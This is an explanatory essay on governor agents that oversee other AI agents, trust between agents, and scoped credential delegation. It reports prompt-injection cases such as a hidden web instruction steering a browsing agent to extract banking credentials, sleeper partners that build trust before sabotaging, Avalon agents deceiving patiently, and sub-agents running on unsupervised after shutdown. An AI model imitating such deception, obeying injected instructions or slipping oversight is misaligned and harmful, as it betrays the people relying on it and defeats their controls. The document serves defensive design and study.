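# Governor agents and trust between AI agents

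## What governor agents and trust frameworks are

A governor agent is an AI system assigned to monitor other AI agents and to report, block or restrict what they do. A trust framework is the set of rules that determine how an agent is identified, what it may do, what evidence others need before relying on it, and how they can stop relying on it.

The need for governor agents and trust frameworks has grown as agents have become able to do more. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of the tools agents use that let them act directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, rose from 27% to 65%. Agents that pass work to one another are newer and less common. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and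 colleagues (2026) found from talks with industry that few organisations had yet connected agents on purpose. The main exception was coding tools in which one agent starts several others to work on parts of a job.

Suppose a manager named Dana asks her company's assistant to book a two-night trip to Lisbon, with flight and hotel, for no more than $1,500. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning a language model in software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. It finds an itinerary but has no access to the company's card, so it messages a purchasing agent that does, asking it to book and pay. A third agent reads their messages and every tool call either one makes, and it can stop the payment.

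Dana is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The assistant delegates when it hands the purchasing agent the booking and some authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as assigning responsibility and accountability for the outcome, as well as dividing up the task.

The purchasing agent also needs to prove that Dana permitted the purchase. It does this with a credential, a digital token that proves identity or permission to a tool or another agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of an owner, Alice, who issues a credential that lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times and then expires automatically. Dana's credential could set a limit of $1,500 and expire on Friday. Without such a token, an agent that lacks a permission could persuade one that has it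 to act, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

All this leaves a transcript, the stored record of an agent's messages, tool calls and, if the company keeps it, chain of thought. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. The transcript is most of the information the third agent, the governor, has.

### Four choices in designing a governor agent

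A governor can use only the information its builders give it access to. At a minimum, it sees an agent's actions, such as searches, bookings and card charges. It may also read outputs, such as messages and documents. If it can read the chain of thought, it may catch a plan before the agent acts, although a model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to be a full account of why it acts. A governor could also monitor internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, but a company that only rents the model usually cannot read them. More extensive monitoring also costs more. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents vet new clients. Logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and other companies would hold much of the data anyway.

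Whether a governor prevents harm or finds it later depends on when it checks the agent's actions. Checking before each action stops a bad payment but also delays every good one. During a run, the governor can check continuously, at intervals, or when an event triggers it. Checking afterwards causes no delay and may be good enough for a draft email, but it is poor protection against actions that Tomašev and colleagues class as irreversible, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database, or sending an email to an outsider. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

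Governors also differ in what they are allowed to do. Web pages can hide instructions to visiting agents, an attack called prompt injection. One such attack directed Perplexity's Comet, a web-browsing agent, to a user's banking site to extract credentials. If the hotel's web page hid an instruction to send on the card details, Dana's governor could report the message, block it, cut the purchasing agent's permissions, or call a person. In October, *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) announced Microsoft's Guardian Agents, which cover many of these responses. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes them as investigating evidence and recommending or applying containment, while people keep control of consequential decisions. Microsoft also announced permissions that shrink or expire as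 an agent's task changes or ends. A governor's mistakes do more harm when it can do more unaided, since a mistaken block leaves Dana without a hotel, while a mistaken report wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

Finally, somebody has to run the governor, whether that is the company that built the model, the organisation that deployed the agents, or an outside contractor. "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority," Abdo writes in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*; the controls must sit where the model cannot bypass or tamper with them. This settles where the governor belongs in the software, but not whose interests it serves. A firm that sells both the agents and their governor has some reason to prefer reports that show few problems.

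Different combinations of these choices have different names. A monitor is a governor agent that reads records and reports what it finds, but does not itself stop an action. A gatekeeper must approve an action before it runs. A rule-based governor is a program that does a gatekeeper's job by applying fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. A rule such as "Refuse any payment above $1,500" needs no language model, so a rule-based governor is strictly speaking not an agent. Much of its appeal is that no cleverly worded web page can change a numerical limit. But the same rule would allow a $1,400 payment to a fraudster.

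Srikumar and Nguyen argue, against people who would rather confine agents than monitor them, that constraints work against predicted failures and monitoring is for the rest. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the monitor will recognise a failure nobody predicted. Microsoft's design uses both constraints and monitoring, with fixed controls around the parts whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

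The industry has no settled vocabulary for these ideas. The most common alternative to "governor agent" is probably "guardian agent", which Microsoft and the research firm Gartner both use. Gartner's *Guardian Agents will Capture 10-15% of the Agentic AI Market by 2030* (2025) divides guardian agents into reviewers that check AI-generated content, monitors that track actions for later follow-up, and protectors that adjust or block actions and permissions. Gartner's term is broader than "governor agent" because it includes assistants that only help a user review a text. Salesforce's *3 Ways to Responsibly Manage Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "governor" agent that manages a whole workflow and "watchdog" agents that alert people. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) use "governance agents" in *The Agent Behavior*.

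### Trust, and what a trust framework has to settle

Before paying, the purchasing agent could ask Dana whether she wants the trip. If it pays without asking, it trusts the assistant. Trust between agents here means relying on another agent's output or action without checking it.

Under this definition, an observer can measure trust by counting the checks an agent skips. Chen (2026) bases an experiment on it in *Trust Between AI Agents*, treating each skipped check as a bet that the partner is reliable. Chen adds that the agent must check less because of its partner's record, not because it is generally careless. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) reaches a similar view with a theoretical model, in which an agent that checks less reduces its checking cost but accepts a risk. That cost grows with the square of how often the agent checks, so checking twice as often quadruples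 it.

One consequence is that an agent that nobody designed to check anything trusts everyone completely. This would be absurd as psychology, but it describes the agent's exposure correctly, because a false message does the same damage whether or not the recipient had good grounds for believing it. Reid and colleagues distinguish the stance, which they call trust, from the property that warrants it, which they call trustworthiness.

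The protocols that agents now use to communicate do not supply those grounds. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points to the two best known: Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which standardises how agents use tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents find and message each other. A trust framework must provide a way to decide whether one agent should rely on another, which requires answers to six questions.

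1. Who is this agent? It needs an identity distinct from that of the person using it, or nobody can later tell Dana's actions from her assistant's. The identity must also last. An agent that can come back under a fresh name leaves its bad record behind.

2. What may it do, and who said so? *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists several ways to limit delegated authority, among them an expiry time, a condition such as "only in the EU", a cap on how many times agents may pass the authority on, and approval by several principals.

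3. What evidence is there that it is reliable? Proof of identity says nothing about conduct. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Hu and Rong with six bases for trust between agents: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. They range from an agent's bare claims about itself to limits that leave it little room to misbehave. How much evidence to demand can depend on the value at risk.

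4. What happens when it fails? Somebody must be able to withdraw permission in the middle of a job, and the withdrawal must reach everything the agent set in motion. Reid and colleagues describe a supervising agent that its operators shut down while the sub-agents it had started carried on, unseen and ungoverned.

5. What record remains, and who can read it? If the purchasing agent belonged to a travel agency, half the transcript would sit on the agency's servers.

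6. Who answers for the outcome? *Who is the 'I' in AI?* separates delegation, which is temporary, from ownership, which binds an agent to a responsible human. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter software, so the chain has to end at a person or an organisation.

The answers are easiest to enforce when one company owns every agent, harder among companies that have agreed on shared rules, and hardest on the open internet, where nobody is in charge.

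### Why the overseer is itself an AI

A person could easily do the governor's job for Dana's one trip, but the job should get harder as agents act faster and make more requests. An error can pass through a chain of agents before anyone has opened the first alert. Reviewers who face too many requests also stop examining them. Reid and colleagues name two such problems, "consent fatigue", in which people approve repeated requests by rote, and automation bias, in which they rely too readily on the machine's conclusions.

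*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the volume of material that investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced after a swarm of agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and about 1.2 million file fragments. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take one person about fifty hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the investigators used AI.

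AI oversight takes computing power, but builders can reduce the amount by checking in stages. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic's filters for policy violations in its models' output once added 23% to the computing needed. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on what the light check flagged. This approach depends on the light check, because any bad output it misses never reaches the second stage.

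An AI overseer saves people from reading the transcripts, but they need grounds for trusting it. If Dana's employer reads the governor's reports and never opens the transcripts, the employer trusts the governor by the definition above. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI evaluator can make the same errors as the agents it evaluates, or defer to them, most plausibly when both run on the same underlying model. Agents can also attack the systems used to establish whether they are trustworthy. Adding a second governor to watch the first would leave the employer needing grounds to trust the second.

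What people can do is measure how often a governor is wrong. Take an invented test of 1,000 agent actions, in which the testers know which ones are bad:

| | Governor flags it | Governor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad actions | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of bad actions that the governor fails to flag, here 5 of 20, or 25%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Prevalence is the share of all actions that are bad, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Because harmless actions so outnumber bad ones, 49 of the 64 alarms are false even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%. The same measures apply to whole runs.

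Outside a test, a company finds false alarms by investigating the alarms. Misses are harder to count because the five bad actions in the middle column look like the 931 harmless ones beneath them. To estimate a miss rate, someone has to plant bad actions or review a sample of the actions the governor allowed.

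## An experiment on how AI agents come to trust one another

Chen designed a game to distinguish an agent that has learned to rely on its partner from one that never checks anyone. Players pay to check a teammate's work, and they can die if they believe a wrong answer.

Four agents, A, B, C and D, must give a four-part password to escape from a room. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent sees only its own puzzle. For the other three puzzles, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round an agent can pass, pay one coin to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins and scores the number it has left if it escapes, or zero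 if it dies.

The same model plays A, B and C. D is a script, and Chen decides in advance which games it gets wrong. The other agents aren't told when D is wrong and have to infer it, either from checking D's puzzle and getting a different answer or from a volunteer's death. In some runs D is always right. In others, which last eleven games, it fails in game 1 only, in the first two or three games, in games 4 and 5, or in games 1 and 5. The agents carry a running summary of events from each game to the next.

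Some models check much more than others whatever their partner does, so Chen compared each model with a version of itself that kept no memory between games. In this experiment, trust is how much less a model checks than its no-memory version does.

Earlier work supports measuring behaviour instead of asking models whom they trust. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) gave three older models a psychological questionnaire about a partner. They also measured how much the models would invest with that partner and how easily the partner could persuade them. The questionnaire answers were either barely correlated with the behaviour or strongly negatively correlated with it.

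### How trust formed

Chen tested six models, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table gives their average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | D always right | Change | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
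| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The four larger models cut their checking by more than half when D was reliable. The samples are small, with five runs per model for a reliable D and ten for each pattern of failures, but these drops are too large to be due to chance.

It is less clear whom the models came to trust. The counts include checks on every teammate, and in the no-memory games only 7% of GPT-5.1's checks were on D's puzzle. Almost all of the fall in its checks therefore came from checking the other agents less, and those agents also ran GPT-5.1. The trust that formed was in a team that kept escaping, of which D was one member.

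Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro checked more when D had failed once, so D's record clearly affected them. This counts against a possibility Chen considers, that the models merely learned that checking is expensive, because D's record should then have made no difference. Sonnet checked equally often with or without the failure, so its numbers in the table are compatible with that explanation, but other patterns of failure did change its behaviour.

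### How trust broke, and how far it recovered

The best test of whether failures break trust is the set of runs in which D was right for three games and then wrong in games 4 and 5, because trust could form before D failed. Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game in those runs, against 1.33 with a reliable D, and Sonnet averaged 2.87 against 2.20. Both models still checked far less than they did without memory. These averages exclude the games in which D was wrong but include the three before it failed, so they don't show exactly how much checking rose after the failures.

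A failure in the first game delayed trust instead. Opus and GPT-5.1 still came to check D less than they would check a stranger, but more than they checked a partner with a clean record. Gemini Pro averaged slightly more checks over ten games of correct answers from D than in its no-memory baseline.

The models checked less in the later games, but for most of them checking did not fall to the level seen with a reliable D before the runs ended. The timing of D's failures mattered as well as their number. When D failed in games 1 and 2, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D, compared with 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Clustered failures therefore led both models to direct more of their checks at D, but left total checking almost unchanged.

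Chen suggests that an agent remembers its partner as a compressed story, and that two failures in a row fit a story of unreliability better than two scattered ones. A simpler explanation is that two errors in a row may be easier to trace to D, since nobody announces D's errors. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The effect of an earlier good record varied by model. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D if the two failures had followed three good games, and 55% if they had come at the start. GPT-5.1 showed the opposite pattern, aiming 92% of its checks at D in the first case and 82% in the second.

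### Small models and spreading suspicion

Chen draws two lessons for people choosing models for a team. One is that the smaller, cheaper models companies often use for parts of a job may waste the money they were supposed to save if they keep checking a reliable partner. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents kept checking even when D was always right, and finished with an average of 0.86 coins each, compared with 3.80 for GPT-5.1.

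GPT-5.4-mini fits the general claim about small models much less well. It checked little to begin with, and with a reliable D it averaged 3.44 coins, more than either Claude model. Chen's main table marks its 41% fall in checking as statistically significant, but the appendix treats it as not significant. After a failure, it checked more than it would with a stranger, and its score dropped below those of the Claude models. So only one model supports the general claim. Chen's practical advice, to test a model's checking habits before putting it in a team, does not depend on that claim.

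Suspicion can also spread from one bad partner to everybody. After D's single failure in game 1, GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks aimed at D from 7% to 48%, and Gemini Pro from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet stayed at about 25%, the share D would get from an even split among the four puzzles. Chen compares this spread of suspicion to collective punishment and warns that one faulty agent could increase the resources used for checking across a whole system.

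The evidence that suspicion spreads is weaker than the warning suggests. Sonnet did not check more in total after D failed once, so it showed no extra suspicion that could spread. Opus made about 0.8 more checks per game than with a reliable D, and multiplying its totals by its shares suggests that slightly more than half of these extra checks went to teammates that had done nothing wrong. Both models singled D out when it failed twice in a row. Checking everyone after one failure may also be sensible, because a volunteer's death shows that some part of the password was wrong but not which part.

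### When a check pays

Chen concludes that "mandated maximal checking is not a safety policy", and the main evidence is again Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the runs where D failed, only 44% of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's. Flash's agents hardly ever volunteered a wrong password, and 99% of their deaths happened because nobody volunteered.

These figures also show that checking protected agents from wrong passwords. Combining the death rates with the causes of death shows that wrong passwords killed about 5% of GPT-5.1's agents and fewer than 1% of Flash's. Flash's agents died instead from delay, which the game makes fatal. Chen also did not tell any model to check everything. Flash chose how much to check, and it may have been indecisive for reasons unrelated to checking. A cleaner test would give one model two sets of instructions, one requiring every check, and compare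 the results.

The claim still holds where checks or delays are expensive, as simple arithmetic shows. Let *c* be the cost of a check, *p* the chance that the partner is wrong, and *L* the cost of an uncaught error. An agent that skips the check has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. If a check always catches the error, checking is worthwhile when *c* is less than *p* × *L*.

Suppose the purchasing agent can verify Dana's itinerary for $2, and booking the wrong flights would cost $400:

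| Chance the itinerary is wrong | Expected loss without a check | Cost of checking | Cheaper choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5% | $20.00 | $2.00 | Check |
| 0.5% | $2.00 | $2.00 | Either |
| 0.1% | $0.40 | $2.00 | Skip |

A good record lowers *p*, so trust saves money by making fewer checks worthwhile. Higher stakes can make checking worthwhile again. If an error would cost $5,000, the expected loss at a 0.1% chance of error is $5, which is more than the check costs. A check that catches only 80% of errors is worth 80% as much as one that catches them all. The cost of delay is part of *c*. If fares rise by an average of $30 while the agent verifies the itinerary, checking costs $32 and loses money even when the itinerary has a 5% chance of being wrong.

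By this rule, it makes sense to require checks on every large payment, but probably not on every message. The best argument for requiring some checks is that the company paying for them may not bear all the losses from errors. If a mistaken payment mostly hurts a customer, the company will check too little because its own *L* is too small.

A check is also worthless if no result could change what the agent does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested whether seven models, most of them newer than Chen's, follow this logic. Chu and Huang wrote 324 scenarios with stated probabilities and costs, so they could calculate the best choice at every step. In 74 of these, the model could pay to test one of two collaborators before work began, and in 32 of the 74 the best choice was not to. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26, and GPT-5.6 Sol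 in none. In one case the test cost 0.30 and saved an expected 0.046. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have saved nothing even if free.

Some models also checked too little. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of the 42 tests that were worth buying. Sonnet 5's heavy checking is some evidence against the idea that only small models waste effort on checks, though each model played each scenario only once.

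Estimating *p* is the hard part in practice, and another of Chu and Huang's scenarios shows how a partner's record should affect the estimate. An agent has a 70% chance of working with a good partner, which succeeds nine times in ten, and a 30% chance of working with a weak one, which succeeds three times in ten. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's quality to a coin toss. On the final job, a failure costs 12 and a guaranteed backup costs 3.5.

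If the first job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good rises from 70% to 87.5%. The possible update then lowers it to 72.5%, because any record is weaker evidence once the partner has changed. The final job would fail 26.5% of the time, for an expected loss of 3.18, so the agent should rely on its partner. If the first job fails, the chance of a good partner drops to 25%, and the possible update raises it to 35%. The expected loss is then 5.88, so the agent should buy the backup.

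Chu and Huang also object to measuring trust by the number of checks. In seven scenarios, Sonnet 5 always paid for an audit when the audit was the best choice. In seven matching scenarios, it could have learned about its partner by dividing up the work differently at a small extra cost, but it never did. Counting its checks would capture the audits but not the failure to learn from ordinary work. Chen's no-memory baseline corrects for a model's general caution, but it does not show whether the model checked the right amount.

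### The Trust-Vulnerability Paradox

Chen's agents hold no confidential information, so the game cannot show what a trusting agent might give away. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this by giving one agent confidential information and having another ask it for help. In their opening example, a project manager's agent needs a team's total salary cost for a budget. The agent holding the records should return only that total, but it often adds names and individual salaries.

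The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the final output contained anything beyond the minimum the task required. The researchers ran 1,488 conversations over 19 scenes, set in a company, on a deep-sea expedition and in a Mars colony. They set trust by writing it into the prompt. At the high level, for instance, the prompt told the agent holding a warehouse password "You trust Jay very much", and at the low level that it did not trust him at all. They labelled the low, default and high levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. These are the rates in AgentScope, the software they mainly used to run the agents:

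| Model | Low trust | Default | High trust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |

The software connecting the agents also affected the results. In AutoGen, another such framework, DeepSeek over-exposed information in 38% of conversations at low trust and 56% at high trust.

Xu and colleagues call their result the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox: more trust between agents makes them better at their tasks but also more likely to reveal too much. Later work has taken this up, and *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) treats both effects as established. Xu and colleagues' data support only the effect on exposure. As evidence of task success, they report that Llama-3-8B rose from 0.05 and 0.22 to 0.71, but those are exactly its over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite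 for success plots over-exposure. Agents that share more may plausibly also finish more tasks, but Xu and colleagues report no separate measurement of task success.

The exposure result has its own limits. Telling an agent that it trusts Jay very much comes close to telling it to share. In one scene, an employee needs the password to rescue gold from a burning warehouse. Disclosing it may be the right decision, but it counts as over-exposure. Each combination of model, framework, scene and trust level averaged only about four conversations.

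Even so, builders write prompts that describe other agents as trusted colleagues, and the rates suggest that such a sentence can make an agent less careful with secrets. Buyl and colleagues similarly found that models became easier to persuade after a prompt told them to trust a partner, even though the partner's arguments had not changed.

Xu and colleagues also tried a governor, which they call a Guardian-Agent. It coached the agent holding the secrets and checked that agent's replies before they were sent. At high trust, this cut the share of conversations that revealed too much from 71% to 36% for Llama-3-8B and from 50% to 40% for DeepSeek. Splitting each secret among several agents cut the high-trust rates to 38% and 39% respectively, but raised exposure at low trust.

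### Partners who choose when to fail

All these experiments simplify the decision of whom to trust. A check in Chen's game is conclusive because anyone can redo a small sum, whereas a purchasing agent that verifies a hotel's cancellation terms may misread them. Chu and Huang gave their models the probabilities that a real agent would have to guess. Xu and colleagues turned off tools, network access and memory, so no agent in their study could earn trust over time.

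The largest omission in Chen's game is a partner with a motive to fail. D fails on a fixed schedule, regardless of the stakes or how closely the others are watching. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had GPT-5.1 agents play repeated games of Avalon, in which a minority of players secretly try to sabotage the group's missions. In 27 of 76 five-player games at a low reasoning setting, the saboteurs let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones. At medium and high settings, they did so in 9 of 12 games. Twelve games are too few to establish that more reasoning produces more patient deception, but the agents clearly can adopt this strategy without anyone scripting it.

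The two players with the best reputations got 46% more places on mission teams than the two with the worst, even though the game reassigned roles at random each time, so a player who was loyal in one game could be a saboteur in the next. One agent warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

Nipu and colleagues call a partner that behaves well until it has enough trust to do damage a sleeper. Against a sleeper, the expected-cost rule fails in its usual form because *p* is no longer independent of *L*. The partner is most likely to fail when the loss would be largest. An assistant that has booked forty taxis correctly has a perfect record, but if it is waiting for a large payment, that record doesn't predict what it will do when one comes. The purchasing agent would have to check large payments however good the assistant's record, and so would lose part of the saving that trust was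 supposed to bring.

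## Passing authority from one agent to another

An agent can misjudge whom to trust, and a patient attacker can cause that mistake when the stakes are highest. Builders can limit what each agent can do, so that less depends on its judgment. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) take this approach to its extreme in *Delegation Without Trust*. They assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes, perhaps through a hidden instruction on a web page, and ask how much damage the attacker could then do.

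One proposed test of a well-governed system has three parts. A hijacked agent must be unable to exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it. A stolen credential must not work outside the agent it belongs to. The agent must also leave a record of who did what and on whose authority.

The test is deliberately pessimistic. It gives a model no credit for resisting most attacks, because a builder cannot know in advance which attack will succeed. Dantuluri and Sundi consider four kinds of adversary. The first manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's purposes (the confused deputy problem). The second steals a credential and presents it elsewhere. The third gets an agent to acquire or use permissions its task does not require. The fourth takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than its part of the job needs.

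### The eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi derive eight requirements from these threats.

1. Traceable authority. Cryptographic proof must connect every credential, through each hand-over, to a person's permission.

2. Narrowing. A hand-over can reduce the authority an agent passes on but never add to it.

3. Binding to a holder. A credential must work only for the agent that received it. Many ordinary tokens are like cash, in that anyone who gets hold of one can spend it.

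4. Short life. A credential should expire soon after the agent needs it, which leaves less time for misuse.

5. Rotation. The system must automatically replace the secret keys that agents use to prove their identity, so that a stolen key soon stops working.

6. Revocation that spreads. A withdrawal of authority must promptly reach every point that checks credentials.

7. A complete record. The log must connect every privileged action to the chain of delegation behind it, and must reveal any tampering.

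8. Enforcement outside the model. Software that the model cannot influence must decide whether an action goes ahead.

The last requirement matters most, because if the model decides what it may do, an attacker who controls the model can decide that too. A prompt that tells an agent never to spend more than $400 fails this requirement, while a payment service that rejects larger amounts meets it and is an example of a rule-based governor.

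None of the eight requirements concerns whether an agent is reliable or well-intentioned, so a company could meet all of them with an agent it had never tested.

### Following one credential

Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that issues credentials to agents and sits between the agents and their tools. Suppose Dana allows her AI assistant to spend up to $2,000 on travel this week. She signs in through her company's usual login, and the broker issues the assistant a token that records her identity, the purpose, the spending limit and the expiry date. The token works only together with the assistant's own cryptographic identity.

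At 2:00 the assistant needs the purchasing agent to book a hotel. It asks the broker to exchange its token for a new one, valid for one hour, that allows spending up to $400 at one hotel, instead of giving the purchasing agent its own token. The broker checks that the original token belongs to the assistant and that the new limits fall within the old ones. It then signs the new token, which only the purchasing agent can use.

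When the purchasing agent tries to pay, the broker verifies its own signature on the token, checks that the token hasn't been revoked, confirms that it belongs to the agent presenting it, and compares the payment with the limits. No language model takes part in the decision.

| Time | Event | Broker's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2:05 | The purchasing agent pays the hotel $350. | Allows the payment and logs the chain from Dana through the assistant to the purchasing agent. |
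| 2:10 | A hidden instruction leads the purchasing agent to try to pay another merchant $150. | Refuses, because the token covers only the hotel. |
| 2:15 | The purchasing agent tries to exchange its token for one with a $600 limit. | Refuses, because an exchange cannot add authority. |
| 2:20 | An attacker presents a copy of the token from another computer. | Refuses, because the token belongs to the purchasing agent. |
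| 2:30 | Dana cancels the trip and revokes the assistant's token. | Cancels that token and the purchasing agent's token, which came from it. |
| 2:35 | The purchasing agent tries to pay the hotel $30 for breakfast. | Refuses, although the token had 25 minutes left. |

Revocation stops further payments but does not bring back the $350, so Dana's company would have to ask the hotel for a refund.

The purchasing agent could still get its $600 by persuading the assistant to issue a second, larger token. The broker would allow this because $600 is within the assistant's own limit. If an attacker controlled both agents, only the limits Dana set would remain.

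Narrowing alone does not protect even Dana's $2,000 limit. The assistant could issue ten tokens of $400 each, all narrower than its own, and the agents holding them could spend $4,000. The broker's four checks do not include a running total. Dantuluri and Sundi's tests represent an action as a tool paired with a resource, so there are no amounts to add up. A broker for real payments would have to track spending across every token descended from Dana's.

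### How far the tests go

Dantuluri and Sundi compared the broker with a simple setup they consider common, in which every agent shares one broad token and the model decides what is allowed. All four adversaries succeeded against the simple setup and failed against the broker. The broker also withstood eleven attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond.

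They then simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with the shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

That last comparison is less impressive than it looks, because 1.5 is the average size of the tasks the researchers assigned. A real sub-agent that had to search a company's shared files would need much wider access. The useful result is that an attacker's reach depends on what someone delegated and does not grow with the size of the company's systems.

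The tests are good evidence that the code enforces its rules, but they do not show how well the broker would work in a company. The tests used no live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet connected the broker to any of the agent frameworks they criticise. They have not released it either, so nobody else can repeat the tests.

They also have a commercial interest in the result. Both work for VotalAI, and the paper describes the company's product, LLM Shield, as a production system built on the same principles. The test results come from the separate broker, about 160 lines of code, so they are not evidence about the product. LLM Shield relies on its customers' existing identity providers for three of the eight requirements (binding, rotation and revocation).

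One attack on the broker did succeed, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected. An attacker who can impersonate the purchasing agent can use its stolen token, so binding a token to its holder is only as secure as the system that identifies the holder.

The broker also controls only the actions that pass through it. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that companies often leave credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent pursuing a goal may find forgotten ones and use them. If the company's card number is in a file that the purchasing agent can open, the agent can enter it on any merchant's website and bypass the $400 limit.

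### What existing software provides

Dantuluri and Sundi found that three public frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight requirements by default. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, and forbidden actions went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they read the code that runs tools. They also cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph and two other toolkits.

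The eight blanks show only what a company gets if it adds no permission controls of its own. The frameworks are not presented as providing these controls, and a developer can add them. Their absence matters mostly because a prototype can go into use before anyone has done so.

The standards that a developer could add are older and more complete. OAuth 2.1 lets a person authorise a program to use a service without giving the program their password, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. OAuth Token Exchange swaps one token for another that records whom the new holder is acting for. SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity and replaces its keys automatically. Mutual TLS and DPoP tie a token to its holder. Macaroons and Biscuit are token formats that let a holder add restrictions but never remove them.

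The table summarises how Dantuluri and Sundi grade these standards and the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Requirement | Model Context Protocol | Other standards that fully provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable authority | Partly | Token Exchange, macaroons, Biscuit |
| Narrowing | No | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Binding to a holder | Partly | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP |
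| Short life | Yes | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, Token Exchange, SPIFFE |
| Rotation | Partly or no | SPIFFE |
| Revocation that spreads | Partly or no | None |
| Complete record | Partly or no | None |
| Enforcement outside the model | Partly | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit |

"Partly or no" marks the places where the paper contradicts itself. In one table, the Model Context Protocol gets partial credit for rotation and revocation and none for the record, while in another it gets the reverse. The researchers graded each specification from their own reading of it and invite readers to challenge the grades.

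Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the necessary parts already exist but nobody had combined them for delegation between agents. Their grades support the claim that the parts exist for six of the requirements. For revocation and the record, no standard in the table gets more than partial credit, so a company that combined all the standards would still have to build something itself. Revocation is probably the harder of the two, because it has to reach every place where a token derived from the original might still work.

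### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024. The latest version is dated 28 July 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The project's release notice, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the project's main software kits.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules on permissions. Suppose Dana's assistant contacts a payment tool without a token. The tool's server refuses the request and tells the assistant where to get one. Dana then approves the access in her browser, and the assistant receives a token that names the payment tool's server. The server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass on the tokens it receives. A compromised calendar tool therefore cannot use the assistant's calendar token to make payments.

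The protocol leaves at least three gaps. One is that authorization is optional, so its rules protect only the servers whose builders adopt them. A survey of 7,973 live servers by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, found that more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

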